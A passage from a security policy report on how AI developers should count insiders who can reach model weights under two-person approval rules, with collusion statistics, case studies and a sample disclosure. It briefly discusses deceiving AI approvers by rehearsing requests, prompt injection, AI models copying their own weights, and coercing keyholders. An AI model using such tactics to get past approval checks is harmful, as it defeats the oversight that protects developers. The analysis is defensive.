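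Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that this one would still let through 11% of the dangerous actions. Willison worries more about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in material it reads. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports a stress test of 128 ambiguous situations in which the check failed to stop 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The two results are compatible because the stress test used deliberately unclear cases, but a thief would also try to make a request for weights unclear.

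If the approver is a model that staff can use freely, an engineer at an AI company could also rehearse a request in private until the model accepts it, which few other attackers can do. Trying out excuses on human colleagues is riskier, since any of them might report it. If every request goes to copies of the same model, wording that deceives one copy will probably deceive the others, much as one false display deceived all of Bybit's signers.

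According to Anthropic, Claude reviews nearly every code change at the company but doesn't approve any, and approval is "still a human call". The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login checks. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

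However, the person who makes the final decision may come to rely on the AI review. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If the human approver only confirms that the AI model found nothing wrong, the AI review is the company's only real check.

Replacing the human approver with an AI model would also raise the example developer's number of people with sole access from six to 44. The 38 ordinary researchers and engineers might still face a stricter check than before, since a good model could refuse requests that a tired colleague would approve. The company should report these 38 separately and say who can change the model's instructions, because anyone who can change them alone can approve their own request.

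A better arrangement for model weights would require approval from both the AI system and a person. The AI system could stop a request or send it to the security team, but it couldn't grant access by itself. The person should record a decision before seeing the AI system's verdict, because seeing the verdict first may influence that decision.

### What a checker can measure

An outside checker can start with the refusal rate. If approvers at the example developer had refused none of last year's 6,240 requests, the checker should be suspicious, though honest staff may have asked only for what they needed. Counting the requests that approvers questioned or narrowed would show more of the checking they did. The checker should also look at each approver separately. When engineers can choose who approves a request, a thief will choose the most careless colleague, so a good average across approvers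 is not very reassuring. Assigning approvers at random would remove that choice.

The strength of the check also depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose each approver has a 30% chance of approving a dishonest request. An engineer who can quietly ask five approvers in turn has an 83% chance of success. If the first refusal alerts the security team and blocks further requests, the chance stays at 30%.

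Time per approval is easy to measure and can expose the worst cases, since nobody can read a request and check it against another record in three seconds. A long approval time is weaker evidence that the second person really checked. The Sydney nurses spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double check, and almost none of those checks were independent. Careful approval need not take much time, though. Spending five minutes on each of the example developer's 120 weekly requests would take ten hours a week, or 15 minutes for each of the 40 people.

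Planted requests are the best of these measures because the security team already knows the right answer. The team submits requests that a careful approver should refuse, such as one for an experiment that has already ended, and makes sure that a mistaken approval gives access only to harmless files. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and others, in which a company tests whether its oversight systems would catch an AI model told to sabotage research.

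A small number of tests proves little, even if approvers refuse every planted request:

| Planted requests, all refused | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

Sixty tests a year would make up about 1% of the example developer's requests. They would give a fair estimate of the average miss rate, but one or two tests per approver wouldn't be enough to identify careless approvers. Ten per approver would mean 400 tests a year, or about 6% of all requests. The tests might also improve attention, because approvers would then see some requests they ought to refuse.

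The checker can also ask approvers to explain what they approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for AI research. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work, who would have to answer without help from AI, and development would pause if those people didn't understand the work well enough. For access requests, a short conversation the next day would be enough, because an approver who can't say what the session was for probably didn't check.

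These measures can reveal inattention, but none can rule out collusion. An approver who has agreed to help a thief can refuse every planted request, spend five minutes on each real one and explain every decision well.

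## How often pairs collude or are coerced, and what that does to the count

Each of the example developer's 38 ordinary researchers and engineers needs one colleague's help to take the weights. How much they add to the count depends on the *second-person failure rate*, or *s*, which is the chance that one bad actor with joint access gets that help by deceit, recruitment or force. Each of the 38 would count as if they had sole access if *s* were 1, while an *s* of 0 would mean they mattered only when two of them turned bad separately.

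No AI company appears to have published an estimate of *s*. The nearest evidence comes from records of employees caught stealing and from a few well-documented crimes.

### How often caught insiders had partners

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 workplace frauds that investigators around the world examined between January 2024 and September 2025. Almost half involved more than one person, and larger groups took more.

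| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE thinks groups take more partly because they can work together to get around a company's controls. That is plausible, but bigger schemes may also need more people. Collusion occurred in 54% of cases in the technology industry, compared with 33% of cases in the United States and Canada.

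Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, which studies insider threats, gives lower figures. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) classifies about 1,100 insiders from its collection of US incidents, most of which reached the federal criminal courts. Of these insiders, 128 (11.5%) worked with another insider and 238 (21.3%) worked with an outsider. Both figures include the 67 people who did both. Another 683 worked alone, and the records didn't show whether the remaining 123 did.

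Excluding the 123 unknown cases brings the two sources closer together. About 30% of the remaining CERT insiders had a partner of some kind, compared with ACFE's 33% for the United States and Canada. The comparison is rough because CERT counts people and ACFE counts frauds.

Collusion between employees matters more for a two-person rule, and only 48% of the accomplices in ACFE's cases were other employees. The rest were mostly vendors and customers, who can help someone submit a false invoice but can't approve a request to open model weights.

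### Why these shares don't reveal *s*

These percentages show how many successful thieves had a partner. They are not estimates of *s*, the chance that a would-be thief who needs a partner gets one, because neither collection includes people who needed a partner, failed to find one and gave up.

The same share of collusion can therefore fit very different values of *s*. Suppose that everyone who can commit a fraud alone does so, and that half of all would-be fraudsters need a partner. For 49% of frauds to involve two or more people, *s* would have to be about 96%. If nine in ten would-be fraudsters need a partner, *s* would be only about 11%. (These figures, and the other calculations in the rest of this section, are this report's own arithmetic.)

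Nobody knows the true proportion. ACFE says more than half of the frauds happened because controls were missing or somebody overrode them, so many of the perpetrators probably never needed an accomplice. Some had partners anyway, perhaps because a partner made the fraud bigger or easier to hide.

Fraud also differs from the theft of weights. The typical fraud in ACFE's sample went on for 12 months before detection, which gave partners time to test each other with small sums. A weight thief may need only one successful copy, and might ask a colleague to join a serious crime without first testing them on a smaller one, which should make recruitment harder. But a foreign government could offer far more than the $125,000 that a typical pair of fraudsters took.

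Thefts of trade secrets are a closer comparison. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) covers 29 cases from the CERT collection in which insiders stole material such as source code or formulas for a foreign beneficiary. About two-thirds fitted the profile of an "ambitious leader", who recruits other insiders to steal for a larger purpose. The rest fitted that of an "entitled independent", who acts mainly alone.

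In 21 of the cases, the researchers could tell what computer access the thief had. Ten of those thieves lacked permission to see what they stole. Six had accounts that didn't cover the material, and four had no authorized computer access. Those four gained access by bribing other employees, stealing their credentials or tricking people. Where the method was known, nobody used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw.

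So insiders who lack access do sometimes get it through their colleagues, which means *s* isn't zero. But the 29 thefts can't show how large *s* is, because they too leave out people who asked a colleague for help and didn't get it.

### Two keyholders at the Northern Bank

A careful, honest second person can also be coerced. In December 2004, a gang stole £26.5 million from the Northern Bank's cash center in Belfast by threatening the families of two officials who held keys to the vault.

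The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* reports the prosecution's account of the robbery. On a Sunday night, men dressed as police officers came to the home of Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager, and told him a relative had been in an accident. Once inside, they put a gun to his head, tied him and his wife up, and later drove her away. Other gang members took over the home of Chris Ward, a junior colleague, and held his family there.

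The gang brought Ward to McMullan's house and told both men what to do. On Monday they went to work separately, carrying phones the gang had given them. Early that evening, Ward took a bag of banknotes out of the building and handed it to someone at a bus stop. A van then took a load of cash from the cash center and returned 15 minutes later for another. The gang ordered the men not to report anything until 11 p.m.

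Prosecutors accused Ward of helping the gang and of changing the work rota to put himself on duty that day. He denied it. 4NI's *Northern Bank Trial Collapses* (2008) reports that the judge cleared him after the prosecution decided to present no further evidence. Prosecutors accepted that the rota change was a chance decision by management.

According to the trial testimony, McMullan was the managerial keyholder for the shift and Ward the supervisory one. Requiring two keyholders would have been a serious obstacle to McMullan if he had tried to steal alone. It was much less of an obstacle to a gang with enough people to control both men's households at once, because the gang could coerce them by threatening their families and didn't need either man to be willing to steal.

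The gang also knew a great deal about the bank's precautions. The prosecution said that the gang knew who the keyholders were and when they worked, had asked McMullan about panic buttons, and had mentioned a talk on kidnapping that he attended the week before. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota*, McMullan insisted that he hadn't known who the other keyholder on his shift would be until the gang brought Ward to his house, which would mean that the gang knew the pairing before he did.

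Needing two people still made the crime more complicated. The Belfast gang had to watch two sets of hostages in different places for about a day, and any of them might have escaped or alerted a neighbor. In Dublin in 2009, another gang stole €7.6 million from a Bank of Ireland cash center by holding three people hostage and coercing a single junior employee.

### A favor for a colleague at Google

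A helper may not know what the help is for. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The alleged trade secrets in them concerned the chips and software that Google uses to train and run AI models, not model weights.

In December 2023, while Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building on three days. The employee later told Google Ding had asked for the scans so that he would seem to be working from his office. The indictment's account of the scans doesn't suggest that the employee knew about the theft.

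The scans didn't unlock any files. Ding's job already gave him permission to open confidential material about the data centers, and the main series of uploads had ended seven months earlier. So this was theft by one person who could open the files alone, not the failure of a two-person rule. But the colleague's favor put false information into a security record that Google used to spot suspicious logins. Someone willing to do that for a friend might also approve the friend's request for weights without asking many questions.

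A court convicted Ding in 2026, but in August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge acquitted him of espionage and upheld the conviction for stealing trade secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

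The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Google didn't discover the first uploads until December 2023, 19 months after they began. An insider who needs no partner may not need to be especially skilled.

### Turning *s* into a count

With an assumed value for *s*, one can work out how many people with sole access would pose the same risk as a group with joint access. Let each of N people turn bad with chance *p* in a given year, independently of the others. A theft can then happen in two ways:

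1. One person turns bad and deceives, recruits or forces a colleague. The chance of this is about N × *p* × *s*.
2. Two people turn bad separately in the same year and join forces. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, and both members of any given pair turn bad with chance *p*², so the total chance is about *p*² × N(N − 1)/2.

Someone with sole access needs no partner, so that person's contribution to the risk is simply *p*. Adding the two chances above and dividing by *p* gives the group's size, measured in people with sole access. Dividing by N as well gives the weight of each member:

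weight = *s* + (N − 1)*p*/2

The approximation works when N × *p* is small, so that two people rarely turn bad in the same year. It slightly overestimates the risk from pairs because it assumes that two bad colleagues always find each other.

For the example developer, N is 38. If *p* is 0.001, meaning one person in a thousand turns bad each year, the second part of the formula is 37 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 0.0185. If *s* is 0.1, each of the 38 people has a weight of 0.1 + 0.0185 = 0.1185, and together they count as 4.5 people.

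Each of the seven share holders needs two partners. If they never recruit anyone, a theft requires three of them to turn bad independently. There are 35 possible groups of three, so the seven holders together count as 35 × *p*², or about 0.00004 of a person with sole access. If a bad holder can recruit each of two others with probability *s*, each holder counts as about *s*² of a person with sole access. At an *s* of 0.1, all seven together count as 0.07 of a person.

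| *s* | The 38 count as | The 7 share holders count as | Total, including the 6 with sole access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.00004 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 1.8 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 38 | 7 | 51 |

The last row is capped at 38, the actual number of people. The formula gives 38.7 because it counts a year with two bad people both as two separate attempts and as a pair.

Both *p* and *s* are illustrative. ACFE and CERT data can't be used to estimate *p*, because they count thieves but not the honest employees who worked alongside them. The nuclear decertification rate can't be used either, because it mostly reflects other problems.

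The count depends much less on *p* than on *s*. At an *s* of 0.1, doubling *p* raises the figure for the 38 from 4.5 to 5.2, and cutting *p* to a tenth lowers it to 3.9. Doubling *s* instead raises it from 4.5 to 8.3. *p* matters more for the risk itself. With a total of 10.6 and a *p* of 0.001, the company would have about a 1% chance of an insider theft each year.

A company that wants to count its 38 engineers as only four or five people therefore has to show that *s* is around 0.1. That is hard to do, because careless approval can raise *s* even without a conspiracy. If approvers let through 30% of dishonest requests, *s* is at least 0.3, and the 38 engineers count as at least 12 people. The company can measure careless approval by planting dishonest requests, but this doesn't measure how often colleagues would knowingly help or give in to threats.

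### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that employees turn bad at random, but a foreign government that wants the weights can choose whom to approach. According to the Software Engineering Institute, outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders in its cases, or 14%. In six of the 29 thefts that Collins and colleagues studied, a foreign organization made the first contact, and one may have done so in some of another 12.

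An attacker with a choice would probably start with someone who doesn't need a partner. As long as the example developer has six such people, its other 45 add little to this risk. If the company took away all six people's sole access, the attacker would have to turn to the 45, who would then matter much more even though nothing about them had changed. A fixed weight for each person can't reflect that change in risk.

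A government could also get two of its own agents hired, and neither would need to risk recruiting a stranger. *p*² would then be a poor estimate of the chance that two employees are both dishonest.

Coercion breaks the assumption of independence in a similar way. If a gang has a 70% chance of controlling one household, its chance of controlling two is 49%, assuming the attempts succeed or fail separately. Needing a second person therefore reduces the danger by only 30%, whereas the formula implies that joint access reduces the danger from the 38 engineers by 98% if *s* is 0.

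The deterrent may be stronger than this suggests, because some gangs don't have enough people to hold two families and others wouldn't accept the added risk of getting caught. But a company that fears a well-organized attacker shouldn't rely on a figure that assumes dishonest employees find each other by chance.

Colleagues also influence one another. In ACFE's data, 63% of the frauds that involved at least two people involved three or more. Perhaps a third person is easier to recruit once two have agreed, or perhaps some frauds need several people. Either way, it would not be safe to assume that each person decides independently.

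A few close relationships can add more to the count than all other pairs combined. Suppose the 38 engineers consist of 19 pairs of close friends or couples, and when one member of a pair turns bad, the other does too 10% of the time. Those 19 pairs would count as 1.9 people with sole access, even if nobody deceived or recruited anyone else. The other 684 pairs would together count as only 0.7 people.

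Rank matters too, since a manager is harder to refuse. If eight of the 38 were managers with an *s* of 0.5 and the other 30 had an *s* of 0.1, the group would count as 7.7 people instead of 4.5. The eight managers would account for more of the risk than the 30 people below them, which a company could miss if it used a single average for *s*.

### Keeping the second person independent

The simplest way to deal with close pairs is to forbid them from approving each other's requests. Barring the 19 pairs of friends or couples would remove less than 3% of the 703 possible pairings, and would stop those pairs from carrying out a theft using only their own approvals. The company could also bar people from approving requests by anyone in their chain of command.

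It is hard for employers to know which employees are close, because employees may not want to disclose a relationship and friendships change. Choosing approvers from another team avoids some of this problem. These approvers have less to lose by refusing and are less likely to owe the requester a favor. But they may know too little about the work to spot a false explanation, so they would need access to the experiment plans of the requester's team.

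Random assignment keeps thieves from choosing their approvers, and it also helps against coercion if the system picks the approver only after someone has made a request. A gang that controlled one engineer and one of the other 37 would then have a 1 in 37 chance of getting the approver it controlled. To get better than even odds on a single request, it would have to control 19 of the 37. A rota drawn up days in advance gives much less protection, because an attacker who obtains it knows whose families to threaten.

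Choosing partners at random is less effective against patient insiders. Suppose a company has a randomly chosen partner watch each session from start to finish, and two of the 37 possible partners are willing to help a thief. The chance of getting one of them is only about 5% per session. But a thief who opens three sessions a week can work honestly until one of them comes up, and the chance of that happening within 13 sessions, or a little over a month, is about 51%. The company would do better to add a second randomly chosen watcher for the few sessions that allow copying.

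The system must also prevent people from repeatedly canceling and resubmitting a request to get the approver they want. Otherwise, random assignment delays a thief by only a few minutes.

Another way to lower *s* is to make recruiting a partner riskier. A colleague who receives an improper offer can agree, refuse quietly or report it. Suppose 2% would agree and 5% would report it, and the thief keeps asking until someone does either. With 37 colleagues to ask, the thief has about a 27% chance of finding a partner before anyone reports the approach. If 30% would report it, the chance falls to about 6%, even though 2% would still agree.

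Tips exposed 43% of the workplace frauds in ACFE's sample, and 55% of those tips came from employees. An AI company could encourage reports by telling staff exactly whom to contact and promising not to punish anyone who reports an approach late. It should also tell staff that odd requests are worth reporting, since a colleague who asks for a small favor may not look like a thief.

Delay helps against both recruitment and force. A 24-hour wait before any session that allows copying, like the one RAND proposes for code changes, would give a partner who had agreed under pressure time to reconsider and withdraw approval. It would also force a gang to hold hostages for longer. The Belfast gang held its hostages for about a day, so a 24-hour wait might have roughly doubled the time in which its plan could fail.

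Limits on outgoing data have a similar effect, since they can prevent a gang from copying all the weights in a single night. Researchers doing ordinary work may accept these limits more readily than a delay, because most experiments don't involve moving the weights elsewhere.

A *duress signal* is a secret way to raise an alarm while appearing to cooperate. An engineer might have two PINs, one for normal use and another that seems to work but alerts the security team and opens a harmless file. The alert has to be silent and the file convincing, because whoever is coercing the engineer may be watching.

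The Northern Bank robbery shows why a company shouldn't depend on such signals. In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*, McMullan recalls that the gang threatened to kill his wife if anything went wrong with the robbery, and that he believed them. Someone under that threat has a strong reason not to use a secret alarm, especially when the gang knows about the bank's kidnap training.

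Random assignment and mandatory delays protect people without requiring them to take that risk. An engineer under threat can truthfully say that nobody can choose the approver or shorten the wait. This protection works best if criminals know about the rules before they choose a target, so a company has good reason to publish both, even if it keeps its duress signal secret.

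## Rules for counting people with joint access, compared

On the example developer's corrected list, six people have sole access, 38 researchers and engineers each need one partner, and seven share holders each need two. Anyone who wants a single number has to decide what to do with the 45 people who need partners. The table applies five rules to the same list. (All calculations for the example developer in this section are this report's own arithmetic.)

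| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out joint access | 6 | 6 |
| Count everyone | 6 + 38 + 7 | 51 |
| Report tiers | None | 6, 38 and 7, with a smallest group of one |
| Divide by the number needed | 6 + 38/2 + 7/3 | 27.3 |
| Weight by risk | 6 + the weights of the other 45 | 10.6 if *s* is 0.1, 27.5 if *s* is 0.5 |

The risk weights come from the formula in the previous section, where *s* is the second-person failure rate. Without the share holders, the two totals are 10.5 and 25.7.

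Dividing by the number of people needed can give a total above one to a group that has no access. This rule counts each engineer as half a person and each share holder as a third, so every minimal group adds up to exactly one. An engineer and two share holders add up to 1.17, but they can't open anything together, because the engineer needs another engineer and the share holders need a third share.

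The fractions also depend on assumptions about behavior. In the risk formula, an engineer has a weight of one half when *s* is about 0.48, so a company that counts each engineer as half a person is in effect estimating that a dishonest engineer would get a colleague's help nearly half the time. Counting a share holder as a third implies an *s* of about 0.58. The company probably has no evidence for either value and may not realize it is assuming them.

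### A measure from voting theory

Voting theorists have a similar problem, because most members of a committee can't pass anything alone but still have some power. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure that power in 1954. In their method, members join a coalition one at a time, and the member whose arrival turns it from losing to winning is *pivotal*. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

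For model weights, a coalition wins when it can obtain them. If one sets aside the share holders, 44 people remain, and there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to fill the first two places in the order. Nobody after second place can be pivotal:

1. If someone with sole access arrives first, that person is pivotal.
2. If an engineer arrives first, the coalition can't act yet. Whoever arrives next is pivotal, since a second engineer completes a pair and someone with sole access doesn't need one.

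Each engineer is therefore pivotal in 37 of the 1,892 cases, when another engineer arrives first and they arrive second. Each person with sole access is pivotal in 81 cases, 43 in which they arrive first and 38 in which they arrive second, after an engineer. So an engineer has 37/81, or about 46%, of the power of someone with sole access.

With *j* engineers and *k* people with sole access, the ratio is (*j* − 1)/(2*j* + *k* − 1), which is always below one half. Including the seven share holders hardly changes the engineers' ratio and gives each share holder about 2% of the power of someone with sole access.

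This is a better argument than simply dividing by two for counting an engineer as slightly less than half a person. But the index is a poor measure of exposure because everyone's shares always add up to one. The six people with sole access hold 26% of the power and the 38 engineers hold 74%. If the company gave another 380 engineers the same rights, the total would still be one, although far more people could take the weights.

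Using only the ratio would avoid this. Counting each engineer as 0.46 of a person gives 23.4 for the 44 people. But the calculation treats every order of arrival as equally likely, so it doesn't account for whether an engineer's colleagues would agree to help. A company with careful approvers would get the same result as one whose approvers never read a request. The ratio also can't be calculated once nobody has sole access, which is what a two-person rule is meant to achieve.

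### How Anthropic groups its insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the subject of the late-2025 dispute, put people who could request access to systems that process model weights in the same group as people who always had it. It classed both as "sophisticated" insiders, and its security standard didn't have to stop them. The standard did cover "basic" insiders, who had neither persistent nor time-limited access to those systems.

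An engineer with no session open fits both descriptions, because they don't have access now but can request it. Anthropic presumably meant to class that engineer as sophisticated. On that reading, the example developer has 43 sophisticated insiders: the three storage administrators, the two engineers who maintain the approver list and the 38 others. The share holders would probably be basic insiders, and so would the identity administrator, who has no formal access but can reach the weights alone.

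The grouping suits Anthropic's purpose of stating whom its defenses could stop, because once a colleague has approved a session, the person using it is about as hard to stop as someone with standing access. Anthropic didn't intend the grouping as a headcount, and it would work poorly as one because the number of sophisticated insiders would be the same whether or not requests needed a second person's approval. Anthropic had moved to version 3 of the policy by February 2026, but its risk reports that year kept the exclusion.

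The dispute was mainly about whether the definition covered cloud companies' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no permission to open the weights. The Anthropic employee who took part had assumed it didn't, and asked around but still didn't know why the policy was worded as it was. If the definition excluded those staff, the employee expected there to be more insiders at Anthropic than elsewhere.

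The critic who had started the dispute answered that this revived the original complaint, because Anthropic's promise would then cover spies among those staff. The employee believed that Anthropic was keeping the promise. Another participant said that well-designed cloud systems prevent the cloud company's staff from accessing a customer's data, even if they can touch the hardware, and cited an independent review of Amazon's system. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have often found ways around such protections.

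The argument ended without agreement, but it exposed two distinctions that any headcount has to make. Physical access to a machine differs from permission to open the weights on it. The employee also pointed out that someone may have permission to use the weights without being able to take a copy away. The critic first gave an estimate in the thousands, then later put the number of outsiders with both the opportunity and a motive at hundreds, or perhaps only tens. None of these figures distinguished people who could act alone from people who needed someone's approval.

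### Whom RAND's caps cover

RAND caps the number of people with access to the weights at 100, 50 or 20, depending on the type of access, but doesn't say whether the caps include people who need approval. It probably counts these people in full, because it also requires several people to approve each full copy of the weights. This means none of the 20 people allowed to make copies can do so alone, so that cap would apply to nobody if it left out people with joint access. It's unclear whether the 20 include executives who only approve copies.

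If the example developer's sessions allow copying, 44 people count toward the cap of 20. By leaving out those with joint access, the developer could report six and appear to comply.

RAND also describes an arrangement in which the number of people matters even without a two-person rule. Each approved researcher could receive a monthly quota of one gigabyte of output from the server that holds the weights, with accounts strictly capped at, for example, 50. One researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to take out a one-terabyte model, while 50 working together would need 20 months. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, which cuts these times to about eight years for one researcher and two months for 50.

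Recruiting 50 researchers would be hard, but a hacker who took over all 50 accounts wouldn't have to recruit anyone, and each extra account would shorten the theft. Under a quota like this, it makes sense to count every account in full.

### Draft standards and legal reports

The March 2026 preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two people for operations on model weights, and at least one must be a custodian, someone with the highest of five levels of vetting. The draft says dual authorization is particularly important partly because private companies' vetting has limits. Two authorized people must be present in the most protected areas at all times, and only custodians may enter without an escort. Even staff one level below must have a custodian with them continuously.

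Suppose four of the example developer's 38 engineers were custodians. Of the 703 possible pairs, only 142 would include at least one of them. The other 561 pairs could no longer open the weights, but a headcount would still show 38 engineers with joint access.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, comes closer to a counting rule. Developers would report the approximate number of employees and contractors at each tier of access, such as sending queries to a model, fine-tuning it (training it further) or reaching its weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. They would also report how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters.

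These tiers reflect what people can do, but not whether they can do it alone. The guide lists multi-party authorization separately, among the mechanisms that prevent misuse. A company could therefore follow the guide and put its six people with sole access in the same tier as the 38 who need a partner.

The guide is meant to help developers write the reports on internal AI use expected under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Delaney and colleagues, the two state laws require companies to describe and follow a plan for managing risk, but set no minimum standard for it. Companies that sign the EU code must protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the European AI Office. Delaney and colleagues say developers have significant discretion over what their reports contain, which probably includes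 how they count people with joint access.

Companies may not define the access they promise to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' safety policies, gave one developer 25% for its indicators of how well it contains its models. The reviewers wanted more detail on what that developer considered "unauthorized access".

### Changes that move the number but not the security

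A useful count should fall when the weights become safer and otherwise stay the same. The next table shows how each rule responds to five changes at the example developer. The tiers are people who need no partner, one partner and two partners. The risk-weighted figures assume that the developer keeps *s* at 0.1 for everyone after each change.

| Change | Leave out joint access | Count everyone | Tiers | Divide by number needed | Weight by risk | Effect on security |
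|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 51 | 6, 38, 7 | 27.3 | 10.6 | None |
| Software approves every request by the three storage administrators, and the company counts this as a second approval | 3 | 51 | 3, 41, 7 | 25.8 | 8.0 | None |
| Every session needs a second approver, who never reads the requests | 6 | 51 | 6, 0, 45 | 21.0 | 6.5 | Little or none |
| Only four of the 38 engineers may approve, and those four may not make requests | 6 | 51 | 6, 38, 7 | 27.3 | 10.0 | Fewer possible partners |
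| Sessions no longer need approval | 44 | 51 | 44, 0, 7 | 46.3 | 44.1 | Much worse |
| The company destroys the backup shares | 6 | 44 | 6, 38, 0 | 25.0 | 10.5 | Very slightly better against theft |

With automatic approval, six people still have sole access by the definition used here, because no other person does anything, although on paper the number falls to three. But the company could get around the definition by paying an assistant to click "approve" whenever an administrator asks. The company could then truthfully report three, because another person would be acting, even though an administrator would be almost certain to get approval.

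Adding a careless second approver has a similar effect on the count of engineers. Dividing the 38 engineers by three instead of two lowers the total by more than six, and the risk-weighted count falls by about four if the company treats each approver as an independent obstacle. The tiers are misleading too, because all 38 engineers move into the group that needs two partners. A reader would need to know how well the approvers check requests to see that little had changed.

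Restricting approval to four engineers cuts the number of working pairs from 703 to 136 (34 requesters times four approvers), but it doesn't change the headcounts or tiers. The risk-weighted count barely changes because it assumes the same *s* as before. In practice, *s* should fall, since a dishonest engineer has fewer people to ask.

In the previous section's first example of recruitment, a dishonest engineer with 37 colleagues to ask had a 27% chance of finding a partner before anyone reported the approach. A dishonest requester who can ask only the four approvers has a 7% chance. An approver can still choose among 34 requesters, so an approver's chance is about 26%. With these chances in the risk formula, the 38 engineers count as 3.6 people with sole access, down from 10.8.

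However, each approver would handle about 25 requests a week instead of three, which might make them less attentive. A gang would also know which four families to threaten.

Counting everyone fails in a more basic way, because the total stays at 51 even if sessions no longer need approval. Destroying the backup shares would lower the total by seven, but it would hardly change the risk of theft, and the company would lose a way to recover its weights.

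### Which rule suits which purpose

For vetting, the company should count all 51 people, just as nuclear forces vet both members of a pair. It can examine the six people with sole access more closely, but leaving the other 45 unvetted would weaken the two-person rule, which depends on each of them being trustworthy.

The count of six is most useful as a list of things to fix, because it shows where a single bribe, threat or stolen account would be enough to reach the weights. It works badly as a public figure for the number of people who "have access", especially once it reaches zero. A company with 500 engineers who could each open the weights with a friend's approval would then report that nobody has access.

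Estimating risk requires the weighted count, given as a range. The company should state which value of *s* it used and why, because lowering *s* from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the total by 17 people even if nothing at the company changes. The weighted count is best suited to internal decisions and to regulators who can examine the evidence behind it.

Comparing companies is harder, because their ranking can depend on *s*. Suppose a second company has nobody with sole access and 60 engineers who each need one partner. Counting everyone makes it look worse than the example developer, with 60 people to 51. Leaving out joint access makes it look perfectly safe. With risk weights, it looks better at an *s* of 0.1, with 7.8 to the developer's 10.6, but worse at an *s* of 0.5, with 31.8 to 27.5. The two are equal when *s* is about 0.24.

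Which company is safer depends on how good the approvers are, and a ranking based on one number would hide this. Tiers show that one company has six people who need no partner and the other has none, without ranking the two. A reader can then ask each company for evidence about its approvers. Tiers are therefore the best choice for a public comparison, provided that companies define them in the same way and publish something about how well the second person checks.

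The Shapley-Shubik index doesn't suit any of these purposes well. It could help a company explain why an engineer who needs one partner matters far more than a share holder who needs two, but the tiers already make that fairly clear.

### A model disclosure statement

A statement based on tiers could fit on one page. The version below is for the example developer. Like the company, the date, test results and other new details are fictional.

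| Item | Disclosure as of December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| What the count covers | Every usable copy of the weights of the company's strongest model, including backups |
| Whom it covers | Employees, contractors and partner companies' staff, according to what they are able to do, whatever the access list shows |
| People who can obtain the weights with no act by another person | 6 |
| People who need one partner | 38, any two of whom can open a session |
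| People who need two partners | 7, any three of whom can restore the backup key |
| Total, counting each person once | 51 |
| Smallest group that can obtain the weights | 1 person |
| Engineers with an approved session open, on average | 2.7 of the 38 |
| People excused from needing approval in the past year | None |
| AI agents that can open the weights outside a person's session | None |
| Tests of approvers in the past year | Approvers accepted 6 of 60 requests that they should have refused |
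| Outside check | Testers with staff accounts looked for other ways to reach the weights and found none |
| Next change | Two people will have to approve any edit to the approver list |

The first two lines settle the questions at issue in the Anthropic dispute. A company would have to count its cloud provider's staff if they can get readable weights out of the machines. If it doesn't know whether they can, it should say so and estimate a range if it can. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers acknowledge uncertainty in their reports, because false precision is worse.

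The statement covers only the weights. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND points out that these insights can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A second approver can't take back what an engineer already knows, so a company would need a separate count of the people who know its most valuable techniques.

The line about AI agents is there because a statement that listed only people would omit an agent that could open the weights without any person's approval. Both the guide by Delaney and colleagues and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treat an AI model copying its own weights as a security risk.

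Six wrong approvals in 60 tests suggest that *s* is at least 0.1, before allowing for colleagues who would knowingly help or give in to threats. With so few tests, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 20%, which would raise the risk-weighted count from 10.6 to 14.6.

Readers can use the last line to check whether the company does what it promised. Once two people must approve edits to the approver list, the next statement should show tiers of 4, 40 and 7 people. A company that published only the total would get no credit for the improvement.

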